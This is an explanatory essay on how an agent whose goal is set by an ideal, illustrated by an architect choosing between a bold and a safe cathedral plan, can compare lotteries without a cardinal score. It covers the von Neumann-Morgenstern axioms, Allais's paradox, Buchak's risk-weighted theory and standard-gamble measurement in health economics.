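# Comparing lotteries over outcomes when a goal gives no cardinal score

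## A goal set by an ideal, and a choice between two gambles

Decision theory studies how a person or other agent should choose when it cannot be sure what its choices will bring about. In the standard version, expected-utility theory, the agent assigns a number to how much it values each possible result and prefers the option with the highest probability-weighted average. Some goals do not come with such numbers. A person may have a clear idea of the perfect result but only a hazy idea of how much worse each lesser result would be. Can someone with such a goal still say which of two gambles is better, and do they need to?

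Richard Ngo's LessWrong essay *On Goal-Models* (February 2026) illustrates the problem with the example of someone who wants to create a great cathedral. This person has some sense of the ideal, perhaps including how each part of the building fits with the others, and cannot judge a cathedral by adding up a few simple features. They may find it very hard to score how far a given cathedral falls short, and just as hard to say whether they would take an X% chance of one cathedral over a Y% chance of another. Ngo adds that the choice between gambles "feels like the wrong question to ask", partly because great artists and architects do not compromise.

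The passage is part of Ngo's larger proposal to describe the goals of intelligent agents as goal-models. A world-model is an agent's internal picture of how the world is, and a goal-model is the same kind of picture, but of how the agent wants the world to be. The idea draws on predictive processing, a theory of the mind in which beliefs and goals are both generative models, meaning models that produce predictions. Beliefs mainly predict what the agent will observe, and goals mainly "predict" what it will do. Because beliefs and goals are the same kind of thing, it makes sense to talk about the distance between them and about moving towards a goal.

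Ngo calls the idea fairly inchoate because he does not know what a world-model is. He suspects that it consists of many smaller, partial models that sometimes disagree, and that the interesting part is how they come to agree enough to produce one prediction. He compares this to a parliament, which one could describe as a device that emits laws, but that description would leave out the bargaining.

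A utility function is much simpler. It assigns a real number to any state of the world, or to any whole course of events. Economists write such functions over baskets of goods, and moral philosophers over the welfare of individuals. Ngo writes that utility functions are "global but shallow whereas goal-models are local but deep". A utility function covers every possible world, but typically uses only a few simple features to do so. The goal-model contains a lot of detail about the cathedral, but may not provide a way to evaluate buildings very different from it.

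Ngo says one advantage of goal-models is that they let us talk about distance from the goal, but he also says that a particular cathedral's distance from the ideal may be impossible to score. These remarks are in some tension, but they fit together if an architect can tell that moving a buttress brings the building closer to the ideal without being able to say by how much. The architect could then rank buildings, at least similar ones. A commenter on the essay made the related point that one can sometimes extract a preference ordering from a goal-model, though perhaps only for the part of the world in which the agent means to act.

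### The bold plan and the safe plan

Suppose an architect has to choose between two plans. The bold plan has a 40% chance of producing the ideal cathedral and a 60% chance of leaving an unfinished shell. The safe plan is certain to produce a decent compromise. The architect likes the ideal best, the compromise next and the shell least.

An outcome is a complete way things may turn out, and here there are three, called ideal, compromise and shell for short. On the usual understanding, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), an outcome includes every fact about the situation that matters to the person choosing. If the architect cares whether the shell bankrupts the diocese, then a shell with a bankrupt diocese and a shell with a solvent one are two outcomes. In *Decision Theory*, Johanna Thoma cites a rule from James Joyce: if adding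 some circumstance to an outcome would make the agent strictly prefer it to the same outcome without that circumstance, the original description leaves out too much. The rule matters particularly for goals set by an ideal. The compromise is worse for an architect who would feel ashamed of having played safe than for one who would not, so the shame belongs in the outcome.

A lottery is a list of outcomes and their probabilities, which add up to 1. The bold plan is the lottery {ideal, 0.4; shell, 0.6}. The safe plan is also a lottery, with one outcome at probability 1.

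A ranking, or ordinal scale, puts outcomes in order from best to worst and carries no information about how much better one is than another. A cardinal score carries more. Its zero point and its unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit, but the ratios of differences between scores mean something. Given a cardinal score u, the expected utility of a lottery is the sum, over its outcomes, of each outcome's probability times its score:

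EU(L) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

### What the ranking leaves open

If the ideal scores 1, the compromise 0.2 and the shell 0, the bold plan has an expected utility of 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.4 and the safe plan has 0.2, so the bold plan is better. If the compromise scores 0.8 instead, the three outcomes stay in the same order, but the safe plan is now better because its expected utility rises to 0.8 while the bold plan's stays at 0.4.

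| Scores for ideal, compromise, shell | Bold plan | Safe plan | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.2, 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | Bold |
| 1, 0.8, 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 | Safe |

With the ideal at 1 and the shell at 0, everything turns on whether the compromise lies above or below 0.4. For scores with any other zero and unit, the quantity to look at is the fraction of the way from shell to ideal that the compromise covers:

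[u(compromise) − u(shell)] / [u(ideal) − u(shell)]

The bold plan has the higher expected utility if the fraction is below 0.4, and the safe plan does if it is above 0.4. At exactly 0.4 they tie. An architect who has only the ranking knows only that the fraction is more than 0 and less than 1. The ranking is enough to compare some other pairs of lotteries. If a rival builder offered a 50% chance of the ideal and a 50% chance of the shell, that offer would have a higher expected utility than the bold plan under every set of scores that fits the ranking. The bold and safe plans are harder to compare because the compromise ranks in the middle, while the bold plan leads to either the best or the worst outcome.

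Economists met this difficulty at the start of the twentieth century, when Vilfredo Pareto and other "ordinalists" argued that the only secure basis for statements about utility is what people choose. Someone who chooses tea over coffee and coffee over milk reveals only an order. As Wolfgang Schwarz explains in the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, scores of 3, 2 and 1 for the three drinks would then be no more correct than 100, 0 and −8, and the option with the highest expected utility would often depend on which scores were used. The ordinalists did not see how anybody could find out how strongly a person prefers one option to another. Ngo's worry goes deeper, because the architect may introspect honestly and find that his own preferences have no such strengths.

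### When a comparison is meaningful

Measurement theorists have a test for the problem with the two sets of scores. In *Basic Measurement Theory*, Suppes and Zinnes (1963) defined a numerical statement as meaningful if and only if its truth or falsity stays the same under every admissible change of the numbers. An admissible change replaces the numbers with others that represent the same facts equally well.

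Their example is the weather. Suppose today's high is 110 degrees Fahrenheit and yesterday's was 100, a ratio of 1.10. In Celsius the highs are 43.3 and 37.8, a ratio of 1.15, so the statement "Today was 1.10 times as hot as yesterday" fails the test. Ratios of differences pass, because they are the same on both scales. For example, if the highs on three successive days are 60, 79 and 99 degrees Fahrenheit, the first rise is 0.95 times the second in both Fahrenheit and Celsius.

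By this test, the architect's comparison of two lotteries is meaningful if it does not change when the numbers in use are replaced by others that represent the goal equally well. If the goal contains only a ranking, any numbers in the same order will do, and the table above proves that comparing expected utilities fails the test. If the goal supports a cardinal score, the only admissible changes are to multiply every score by the same positive number and to add the same constant to each. For example, multiplying the scores 1, 0.2 and 0 by 100 and adding 50 gives 150 for the ideal, 70 for the compromise and 50 for the shell. The bold plan then averages 0.4 × 150 + 0.6 × 50 = 90, which is still higher than the safe plan's 70. Such changes never reverse the order, because the probabilities in each lottery add up to 1, so the constant raises both averages by the same amount and the multiplier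 scales both by the same factor. Suppes and Zinnes prove the corresponding result for temperature, where it is meaningful to say that the average high in January exceeded the average high in February.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) makes the same distinction between the two kinds of scale. In its example, one 50-50 gamble has prizes with ordinal scores of 2 and 4, and another has prizes with scores of 0 and 5, so the first has the higher average, 3 to 2.5. Raising the top score from 5 to 10 keeps the prizes in the same order but gives the second gamble the higher average, 5 to 3.

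Suppes and Zinnes allow that their condition may be necessary for meaningfulness without being sufficient, so a comparison that passes might still be of no interest to anyone who builds cathedrals. A comparison that fails shows only that averaging arbitrary numbers cannot support choosing the bold plan. The architect may have another reason to choose it. The test depends almost entirely on how we interpret "represent the goal equally well", because people who disagree about which facts belong to the goal will disagree about which numbers are admissible.

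### Three claims about the architect

Three claims about the cathedral are easy to confuse: that the architect does not need to compare the plans, that no comparison of them exists, and that no score exists before the architect chooses. An argument for one often does not support the others.

Ngo's remark about the wrong question concerns whether a comparison is needed. An architect could have a definite preference between the bold plan and the safe plan and never need to consult it, for instance because the work consists of correcting the building as it goes up. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson has defended a stronger position about value in general, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* describes. Anderson thinks it "foolish, boring, and stultifying" to rank all works of art by their intrinsic worth, and holds that where a comparison would serve no practical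 function, the statement that one thing is better than the other has no truth value. This stronger claim depends on a particular theory of value, and it gives little help to an architect with two sets of drawings and money to build only one. The philosopher Ruth Chang has replied to Anderson that people do sometimes have to make the comparisons in question, and the architect seems to be in that position.

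Chang's *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability* distinguishes the lack of a common unit from the lack of any comparison. Two things are incommensurable if no cardinal unit can measure the value of both. They are incomparable if no relation such as "better", "worse" or "equally good" holds between them. Incomparable things are always incommensurable, but incommensurable things may still be comparable. For example, no unit measures the value of both a new car and a donation to Oxfam, yet the donation may be morally better. So the lack of a unit of cathedral quality does not show that the bold plan is neither better nor worse than the safe one.

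Chang also holds that every comparison is made in some respect. The plans might compare easily as ways of giving a congregation a roof and hardly at all as ways of serving the architect's vision. She uses a third term, "noncomparable", for cases where the respect does not apply, as when someone asks whether the number four is tastier than beauty. The architect's case is different because both plans are attempts at the cathedral, so the vision applies to both.

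Still, Chang's examples help less here than they seem to. They rely on plain judgements of better or worse, which the architect already has for the three buildings. The ranking of buildings does not determine a ranking of gambles over buildings, so a preference for the bold plan needs some other basis. Whether the architect has one depends in part on what a preference is. Expected-utility theory requires completeness, which means that of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent. If a preference is only a disposition to choose, as many economists hold, completeness is guaranteed because the architect will end up doing something. If a preference is a judgement that one option is more desirable, as most philosophers hold, the architect may have made no such judgement and be unable to make one.

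The remaining claim is that no score exists before the choice. This would damage expected-utility theory as it is most naturally read. According to *Consequentialism and Preference Formation in Economics and Game Theory* (2017), students who first meet expected utility tend to think it explains preferences for lotteries in terms of preferences for outcomes. The agent first knows what each prize is worth, then uses those values to evaluate the gamble. On this reading, an architect with no number for the compromise could not evaluate a gamble that involved it.

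Many decision theorists are constructivists, who hold that an agent's preferences define its utility function, so nobody should expect to find the score by introspection. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that preferences between lotteries yield a cardinal score if they meet certain conditions. Realists take utility to be something real in the agent, such as strength of desire, and some of them think the agent can know it directly. According to Thoma, an agent whose preferences violate the conditions still has utilities for a realist, and is irrational if it fails to maximise their expectation, whereas for a constructivist it has no utility function and the advice to maximise expected utility is empty. But the realist's advice is useful only to agents who have access to the strength of their own desires, and Ngo's architect appears not to.

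The architect can't say how good the compromise is on a scale from 0 to 1, which counts against one reading of expected-utility theory but not against the constructivist reading. A constructivist would instead ask the architect to choose between the compromise for certain and a gamble that gives the ideal with a stated probability and the shell otherwise. If the architect refuses the gamble at a 40% chance of the ideal and accepts it at 90%, the compromise's utility lies between 0.4 and 0.9, with the shell set at 0 and the ideal at 1.

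## How choices between lotteries yield a cardinal score

The constructivist's question to the architect is the measuring step in a theorem that revived expected-utility theory. Few economists still supported the theory by the early 1940s, as Moscati recounts in *The History and Methodology of Expected Utility*. It regained support after von Neumann and Morgenstern rebuilt it on preferences alone in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). They imagined an agent who can say which of two prospects it prefers, including lotteries, which combine several outcomes with stated probabilities. They did not assume that the agent can tell how much stronger one preference is than another. They showed that if the agent's preferences between lotteries satisfy certain axioms, then there are scores for the outcomes such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

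The theorem takes the probabilities as given. Von Neumann and Morgenstern interpreted them as long-run frequencies, which suits repeated events such as dice rolls better than a one-time event such as building a cathedral. They noted that preference and probability could be treated together, and Leonard Savage did this in 1954. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Savage's theorem derives both the agent's scores and its degrees of belief from its preferences. The architect's 40% can therefore be a degree of belief rather than a long-run frequency.

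### The four axioms

The notation L ≿ M means that the agent finds lottery L at least as good as lottery M, L ≻ M means that it strictly prefers L, and L ~ M means that it is indifferent. The lottery pL + (1 − p)N gives L with probability p and N otherwise, where L and N can be outcomes or lotteries. The usual modern version of the theorem has four axioms, which apply to all lotteries L, M and N.

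| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent | L ≿ M or M ≿ L |
| Transitivity | If L is at least as good as M, and M at least as good as N, then L is at least as good as N | If L ≿ M and M ≿ N, then L ≿ N |
| Continuity | If M ranks between L and N, some chance of L against N is exactly as good as M | If L ≿ M ≿ N, then M ~ pL + (1 − p)N for some p from 0 to 1 |
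| Independence | Mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, leaves their order unchanged | L ≿ M if and only if pL + (1 − p)N ≿ pM + (1 − p)N, for every p above 0 and up to 1 |

Von Neumann and Morgenstern divided up the conditions differently, and none of their axioms is called "independence". According to Lenfant's *Everything You Always Wanted to Know About Utility Measurement*, a review of Moscati's history of the subject, Paul Samuelson coined the term later. The theorem also assumes that the agent treats a gamble whose prizes are gambles as equivalent to a single gamble with the same overall probabilities.

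### From the axioms to the score

The proof turns every lottery into a gamble between the best outcome and the worst, which for the architect are the ideal and the shell. G(p) denotes the gamble that gives the ideal with probability p and the shell otherwise, so the bold plan is G(0.4).

A larger chance of the ideal is always better. If a draw from a hundred tickets decides the result, 40 tickets give the ideal under both G(0.5) and G(0.4), and 50 give the shell under both. The other 10 give the ideal under G(0.5) and the shell under G(0.4). By independence, the 90 shared tickets don't affect the architect's preference, so he prefers G(0.5) because he prefers the ideal to the shell. The same reasoning applies to any other pair of chances.

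For any outcome x, continuity implies that there is a probability p at which the architect is indifferent between having x for certain and taking G(p). There is only one such probability, because if there were two, the gamble with the larger one would be better. This probability is the score u(x). The ideal scores 1, the shell scores 0, and every other building scores from 0 to 1.

The last step is substitution. Suppose a lottery gives x₁ with probability p₁, x₂ with probability p₂, and so on. By independence, replacing x₁ with its matching gamble G(u(x₁)) leaves the lottery exactly as good as it was, and so does replacing each of the other outcomes in turn. Every branch of the lottery now ends in either the ideal or the shell, and the overall chance of the ideal is

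p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

This is the lottery's expected utility. Every lottery is therefore exactly as good as a gamble whose chance of the ideal equals the lottery's expected utility. A larger chance of the ideal is better, so the lottery with the higher expected utility is better.

Suppose the architect is indifferent between the compromise and a lottery with a 70% chance of the ideal and a 30% chance of the shell. The compromise then scores 0.7. The safe plan is as good as a 70% chance of the ideal, and the bold plan offers only a 40% chance, so the safe plan is better. The score can also be used to rank plans the architect has never considered. If a third plan has a 20% chance of the ideal, a 50% chance of the compromise and a 30% chance of the shell, its expected utility is 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.55. He should rank it above the bold plan and below the safe one.

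### How far the preferences fix the numbers

Setting the shell at 0 and the ideal at 1 was a convention. Suppose v is another set of scores whose averages put all lotteries in the same order. Each outcome x is exactly as good as G(u(x)), so v must give the two the same value:

v(x) = u(x)v(ideal) + [1 − u(x)]v(shell) = v(shell) + [v(ideal) − v(shell)]u(x)

So v is just u multiplied by a positive number, with a constant added, and those are the changes that any cardinal score allows.

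Baccelli and Mongin (2016), in *Choice-based cardinal utility*, point out that the scores are unique only if lotteries must be compared by their average score. They call such scores "relatively" cardinal, because other formulas can represent the same preferences with different scores. For example, the ideal, the compromise and the shell could instead score 2.72, 2.01 and 1, which are the exponentials of 1, 0.7 and 0. The new formula values a lottery by raising each score to the power of its probability and multiplying the results. It gives the safe plan 2.01 and the bold plan 1.49, and it ranks every lottery over the three buildings exactly as expected utility does. But on the new scores the compromise is only 59% of the way from the shell to the ideal, so the architect's preferences between lotteries can't by themselves establish that it is "really" 70% of the way up.

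### The dispute over what the number measures

It is tempting all the same to read the 0.7 as strength of preference, so that moving from the shell to the compromise matters more to the architect than moving from the compromise to the ideal. Von Neumann and Morgenstern encouraged this reading. In one of their examples a person prefers tea to coffee and coffee to milk, and has to choose between a cup of coffee and a glass that a 50-50 chance device will fill with tea or milk. If the person takes the coffee, they wrote, it is plausible to estimate that the preference for coffee over milk exceeds the preference for tea over coffee. The algebra seems to agree, since

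u(coffee) > ½u(tea) + ½u(milk)

is the same inequality as

u(coffee) − u(milk) > u(tea) − u(coffee)

Economists argued about this for more than a decade. According to *The Early Debates* on the HET Website, Samuelson and William Baumol at first condemned the theorem because its cardinal scores seemed to return economics to where it had been before Pareto. Others welcomed it because they thought it had revived the nineteenth-century idea of utility as measurable satisfaction.

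In 1957 R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa argued against the strength reading, and Baccelli and Mongin endorse their argument. The meaning of the scores comes only from the axioms that produce them. Those axioms concern preferences between lotteries and do not compare the strength of preferences. So differences in score describe the agent's attitude to gambles, and anyone who wants them to measure strength of preference as well has to add axioms and defend them.

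Suppose two architects would each give up the compromise for a gamble between the ideal and the shell only if the chance of getting the ideal were at least 70%. The first feels that the compromise is 70% as far above the shell as the ideal is, and is neutral about risk. The second feels that it is only 40% as far above the shell, but dislikes risk. The calibration gives the compromise a score of 0.7 in both cases.

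Daniel Ellsberg wrote in 1954 that a "thing" is "what is measured by a particular operation", a phrase Lenfant reproduces from Moscati's history. On that view, offering gambles and asking about strength of feeling are different operations, and their results may not match. In a 1958 paper quoted in an Econlib post, Baumol argued that the new index is "just an ordinal measure" in the older economists' sense. This is partly right, because any formula that puts the lotteries in the same order represents the preferences equally well. But Baccelli and Mongin reply that people who called the scores ordinal missed how tightly the averaging formula constrains those scores. As long as the architect compares lotteries by averages, he can't change the compromise's score from 0.7 to 0.2, although both numbers fit the ranking.

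According to Moscati, there is still no consensus on whether utility expresses how intensely someone desires an outcome. To choose between the two plans, the architect only needs to read utility as describing attitudes to gambles. On that reading, the architect should not treat 0.7 as a measure of how good the compromise is as a cathedral.

Strength of preference can have a scale of its own, with no lotteries involved. Pareto had remarked that a consumer might know whether one change brings more satisfaction than another, but he thought such comparisons too imprecise for science. Oskar Lange took up the idea in 1934 with a faulty proof, and in 1936 the mathematician Franz Alt supplied a sound one. As Baccelli and Mongin describe it, Alt began with an ordering of changes: moving from x to w is at least as great an improvement as moving from z to y. Given suitable axioms, there is a score for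 which this holds exactly when

u(w) − u(x) ≥ u(y) − u(z)

Once again, only the zero point and the unit are arbitrary, provided that differences in score represent the comparisons. The architect could use this method if he could sketch nine buildings between the shell and the ideal, with all ten steps equal improvements. If the compromise matched the seventh sketch, it would score 0.7.

The economist R. G. D. Allen objected in 1935 that no choice could show which of two changes a person values more, and that such comparisons would have to rest on introspection. Patrick Suppes and Muriel Winet answered in 1955 with the example of a housewife who owns a toaster and a waxer and may trade either the toaster for a waffle iron or the waxer for a blender. Her choice would indicate which change she values more. An architect with two unfinished buildings and money to improve only one would face a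 similar choice.

But Alt's score does not settle the choice between the bold plan and the safe plan, because his axioms contain nothing about chance. An architect who scored the compromise at 0.7 by this method would still need a reason to compare lotteries by averaging the scores rather than giving extra weight to the worst case.

### Which axioms an ideal might break

Transitivity looks safe if the ideal is a single fixed standard, but less so if the architect's attention shifts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who compares one pair of cars by speed, another by safety and a third by beauty, and whose preferences may therefore form a cycle. A cycle could also arise if a mind is a parliament of partial models, as Ngo pictures it. Suppose one model ranks three designs A, B, C by structure, a second ranks them B, C, A by light, and a third ranks them C, A, B by ornament.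 A majority then favours A over B, B over C, and C over A. John Broome responds to such cases that transitivity is part of the meaning of "better". If he is right, an architect with cyclic preferences has not yet worked out which design is better.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern doubted completeness more than any other axiom. They thought that anyone who can imagine two situations can also imagine facing them with given probabilities, but conceded that a person may be unable to say which of two prospects is preferable. They suggested that a theory without completeness could still represent utility as a list of several numbers, but called it more complicated and less satisfactory. The axiom covers a huge number of comparisons because any mixture of two lotteries is another lottery. Ngo's architect, who struggles with a single comparison, seems likely to violate it. An architect who sees no worth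 in anything short of the ideal, or who would not accept the slightest risk of a shell for any chance of the ideal, may also violate continuity.

A goal set by an ideal can make the value of each part of a cathedral depend on the other parts without violating independence. A rose window that improves one nave might ruin another, so the architect can't value the window separately. But the window and the nave exist together in one building, and the outcome is the whole building. Independence concerns outcomes of which only one will happen, so one outcome can't complement another as the window complements the nave. Von Neumann and Morgenstern relied on this point when they defended their axioms about mixing.

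### Allais's challenge to independence

Now suppose the architect needs a licence from the city and has a 25% chance of getting it. If the city refuses, he must abandon the site as an unfinished shell under either plan. The safe plan now has a 25% chance of producing the compromise, and the bold plan has a 10% chance of producing the ideal. Both are the original plans mixed with the same 75% chance of the shell, so independence requires him to rank them as before. Yet he may well prefer the safe plan when it guarantees a usable church, and the bold plan when he will probably end up with a shell either way. No score for the compromise fits both preferences, because the first requires a score above 0.4 and the second requires one below 0.4.

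The French economist Maurice Allais introduced the most famous example of this kind in the early 1950s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a version in which a draw from a hundred numbered tickets determines the prize:

| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L₁ | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| L₂ | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| L₃ | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
| L₄ | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

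Many people prefer L₂ to L₁, because they don't want to risk getting nothing when they could have $2,400 for certain. Many of the same people prefer L₃ to L₄, because they will probably get nothing either way and the larger prize seems worth a little extra risk. But L₁ and L₂ give the same prize on tickets 35 to 100, and so do L₃ and L₄. On tickets 1 to 34, L₁ is identical to L₃ and L₂ is identical to L₄. Preferring L₂ to L₁ requires 0.34u($2,400) to be greater than 0.33u($2,500) + 0.01u($0), and preferring L₃ to L₄ requires it to be smaller.

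Defenders of independence say that these people are making a mistake that could cost them money, as in the case of the licence. Suppose the architect signs up for the bold plan while the licence is in doubt. When the licence arrives, he faces the original choice again and prefers the safe plan, so he pays a fee to change the contract. He ends up with the compromise, but has paid a fee he could have avoided by choosing the safe plan at the start. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes such inconsistency over time as the most widely discussed worry about theories that drop independence. The architect could avoid the fee by sticking to his original contract, but he would then be building the plan he now considers worse. Whether that is irrational depends on whether having made a plan can give someone a reason to carry it out, and critics of independence often hold that it can.

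One can also keep the axiom and describe the outcomes in more detail. A shell that results from turning down a guaranteed compromise may bring regret or reproach that a shell without that history would not. If the architect cares about the difference, these count as two outcomes, like the compromise with and without shame, and his preferences no longer break independence. But if every apparent violation justifies a new description, the axiom rules out no preferences. The theorem also requires preferences over every mixture of the outcomes, including lotteries that lead to "a shell after turning down a guaranteed compromise" when nobody had guaranteed a compromise. It is hard to know what a preference about such a lottery would be.

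Von Neumann and Morgenstern noted that people may also enjoy or dislike taking a chance in itself, and admitted that their axioms do not allow for a separate "utility of gambling". A goal set by an ideal is probably most likely to cause trouble here. An architect who admires great artists for refusing to compromise may value the attempt itself, and it is unclear whether the attempt counts as part of the resulting building or part of the gamble.

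### Buchak's alternative

The philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory allows the architect's pattern of choices without adding regret to the outcomes. It gives the agent a risk function r as well as a score. The function turns a probability into the weight that the agent gives to benefits it receives only with that probability. It starts at r(0) = 0, ends at r(1) = 1, and never decreases. For a gamble with two outcomes the value is

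u(worse outcome) + r(p)[u(better outcome) − u(worse outcome)]

where p is the probability of the better outcome. With more outcomes, the agent starts from the worst one and adds each further improvement, weighted by r of the chance of doing at least that well. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. A cautious agent has a function that curves upwards, so that small chances of a benefit count for less than their probability.

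For example, let r(p) = p/(2 − p), and let the ideal score 1, the compromise 0.3 and the shell 0. The plans then have these values:

| Situation | Safe plan | Bold plan | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| No licence needed | 0.300 | 0.250 | Safe |
| 25% chance of a licence | 0.043 | 0.053 | Bold |

The architect prefers the safe plan in the first situation and the bold plan in the second, which violates independence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that an upward-curving risk function can produce Allais's pattern too.

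The example also separates this architect's utility for the compromise from his caution, which the earlier calibration could not do. He is indifferent between the compromise and about a 46% chance of the ideal, because r(0.46) is roughly 0.3. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's procedure would therefore score the compromise at 0.46. On Buchak's account, its utility is only 0.3, and the rest of that score comes from his caution.

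But this theory doesn't help an architect who has only a ranking, because its formula uses differences between scores. With the same risk function, lowering the compromise's score from 0.3 to 0.2 keeps the ranking of the three buildings the same but makes the bold plan better even without the licence, with a value of 0.25 against 0.2. Buchak's theory has its own theorem, which derives both the score and the risk function from preferences and, as before, fixes the score up to a choice of zero point and unit. The architect's preferences now have to be definite enough to determine the risk function as well as the score.

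### The charge of circularity

Von Neumann and Morgenstern expected readers to suspect that they had obtained a numerical scale only by assuming one. They replied that they had assumed only that an agent can combine imagined events with probabilities and has preferences about the combinations. They acknowledged that the scores should be averaged because they had "practically defined" numerical utility as "that thing for which the calculus of mathematical expectations is legitimate".

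Deriving a score from choices between lotteries is not mathematically circular, because the axioms contain no scores and a person's preferences can violate them. For someone with Allais's preferences, no assignment of numbers to outcomes gives expected scores that match those preferences.

The charge is more serious if the architect wants advice. Suppose he asks why he should choose the safe plan, and a decision theorist answers that its expected utility is 0.7, against 0.4 for the alternative. The 0.7 means only that he would want a 70% chance of the ideal before giving up the compromise, so the theorist has just restated the architect's own preference as a number.

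In the running example, the bold plan is itself one of the calibrating gambles. To score the compromise, the architect has to say which chances of the ideal he would gamble on instead, including the 40% chance that the bold plan offers. If he can answer at 40%, he has already chosen between the plans and doesn't need the score. If he can't, he may still be sure that he would refuse a 50% chance, in which case he should refuse 40% too. But if he is unsure about every chance from 30% to 80%, the theorem gives him no way to continue.

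The theorem is more useful to someone who has clear preferences about simple gambles and must choose between complicated ones. With twelve possible buildings, the architect would set the best at 1 and the worst at 0 and calibrate the other ten. Those ten answers would fix his preferences over every lottery on the twelve buildings, including many that he could not judge directly. The theorem can also expose a conflict between his judgements. If he calibrates the compromise at 0.7 and then chooses the bold plan, he has broken an axiom or changed his mind, but the theorem does not determine which judgement he should give up.

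Von Neumann and Morgenstern did not think the haziness of ordinary preferences was a good objection to measuring them. They pointed out that people's judgements of heat are also hazy, but physicists learned to measure heat, and people now use the results in everyday life. The comparison applies to an architect who has a preference but is not yet clear about it, since patient questioning may bring it out. But a body has a temperature before anyone measures it, whereas the architect may have no preference at all between the compromise and a 50% chance of the ideal. In that case, pressing him for an answer may create the preference that the calibration was supposed to measure.

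## What people and language models do when asked to choose between lotteries

Health economists ask patients and the public a version of the architect's calibrating question called the standard gamble, in which an illness replaces the compromise, full health replaces the ideal and death replaces the shell. Respondents imagine choosing between living with a condition for the rest of their lives and taking a treatment that either restores full health or kills them at once. The condition's score is the chance of success at which the respondent is indifferent between the two, so someone who is indifferent at a 10% risk of death scores the condition at 0.9. According to *A standard gamble study to determine health state utilities associated with seizures*, experts generally think this method has the strongest theoretical basis of the choice-based methods, because it rests on expected-utility theory.

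Interviewers usually approach the answer in steps. In *What Rankings, Ratings, and Utilities Do Breast Cancer Patients Place on Tissue- and Implant-based Breast Reconstruction?*, an interviewer might offer a good reconstruction for certain, or a gamble with a 95% chance of an excellent one and a 5% chance of a poor one. If the patient took the gamble, the interviewer lowered the chance of an excellent result to 90%, and kept lowering it until the patient preferred the certain result. *A pilot Internet "Value of Health" Panel* describes a website that started with low chances of success and raised them instead. The website also rejected illogical answers, such as taking the gamble at one chance of full health and turning it down at a better one, so we can't use the panel's answers to test whether people avoid even this simple inconsistency.

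Some respondents accept no risk at all, which can make their scores misleading. *Developing a Valuation Function for the Preference-Based Multiple Sclerosis Index* describes a questionnaire in which patients chose the highest risk of death they would accept, from 0% upward in steps of 5%. If a patient picks 0%, the condition gets a score of 1, the same as full health. The condition may be so mild that a 5% risk of death is too much, or the patient may be unwilling to accept any risk of death for any benefit. Similarly, an architect might not accept even the slightest risk of a shell. The procedure would then give his compromise the same score as his ideal, although he prefers the ideal. Smaller steps between the percentages would not help, because his preferences violate continuity.

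### One preference, two questions

In the standard gamble, a researcher fixes the outcomes and asks for a probability. A researcher can also fix the probabilities and ask which outcome, if certain, would be just as good as the lottery. This outcome is called the certainty equivalent. For example, the architect could say which building, if he were sure to get it, would be as good as the bold plan. Suppose he chooses a modest parish church. If someone later asks what chance of getting the ideal rather than the shell would be as good as that church, he should answer 40%.

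Hershey and Schoemaker (1985), in *Probability Versus Certainty Equivalence Methods in Utility Measurement*, ran this check on people. Each subject answered one kind of question and then a linked question of the other kind. The answers were seriously inconsistent in all four experiments, and the probability questions gave systematically higher utilities. For the parish church, that would mean an answer of perhaps 55% instead of 40%.

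Dropping independence does not explain the clash. Buchak's theory, which reweights probabilities, also requires the two answers to match, because in both the architect is indifferent between the same church and the same gamble. Hershey and Schoemaker found that random error would bias the answers too, but not in the pattern they saw. They prefer the explanation that the probability question changes the point from which people judge the gamble. People seem to treat a sure thing they are offered as already theirs, so they see a gamble that offered only gains as risking a loss as well, and they demand better odds. If that is right, an architect who starts from the church will look more timid than one who starts from the bold plan, and it is hard to see why either answer should count as his real preference.

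Certainty seems to cause part of the trouble. *Lottery Equivalents* criticises the conventional methods because the utilities they produce depend on the probabilities in the questions, and it recommends comparing lotteries with other lotteries instead of with sure amounts. Andreoni and Sprenger (2010), in *Uncertainty Equivalents*, found that expected utility performed well away from certainty but failed near it for about 40% of their subjects. A researcher might therefore offer the architect a 50% chance of the compromise and otherwise the shell. If he finds this as good as a 35% chance of the ideal and otherwise the shell, the compromise scores 0.35/0.5 = 0.7. This may well be a better measurement, but the architect's actual choice includes a safe plan that is certain, and expected utility predicts that kind of choice worst.

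Wording can also affect people's answers. In *Parents of healthy children assign lower quality of life measure to scenarios labeled as cancer*, researchers in Indianapolis asked parents in pediatric waiting rooms to value illness scenarios. They randomly assigned the parents to read about either "cancer" or "a serious illness" in otherwise identical text. Parents who read "cancer" assigned a lower quality of life. This need not be a mistake, because the word may tell a parent something about treatment or prognosis that the rest of the text leaves out. In that case, the two groups were valuing different outcomes. Hershey and Schoemaker's result is harder to defend this way.

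### Trades that people refuse to consider

A person may also find the question insulting. Fiske and Tetlock write in *Taboo Trade-offs* that people asked to put a price on their children or their loyalty to their country find the request morally offensive as well as confusing. Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) studied such reactions experimentally in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*. They call a value sacred if a moral community treats it as infinitely important and so forbids its members to weigh it against ordinary goods.

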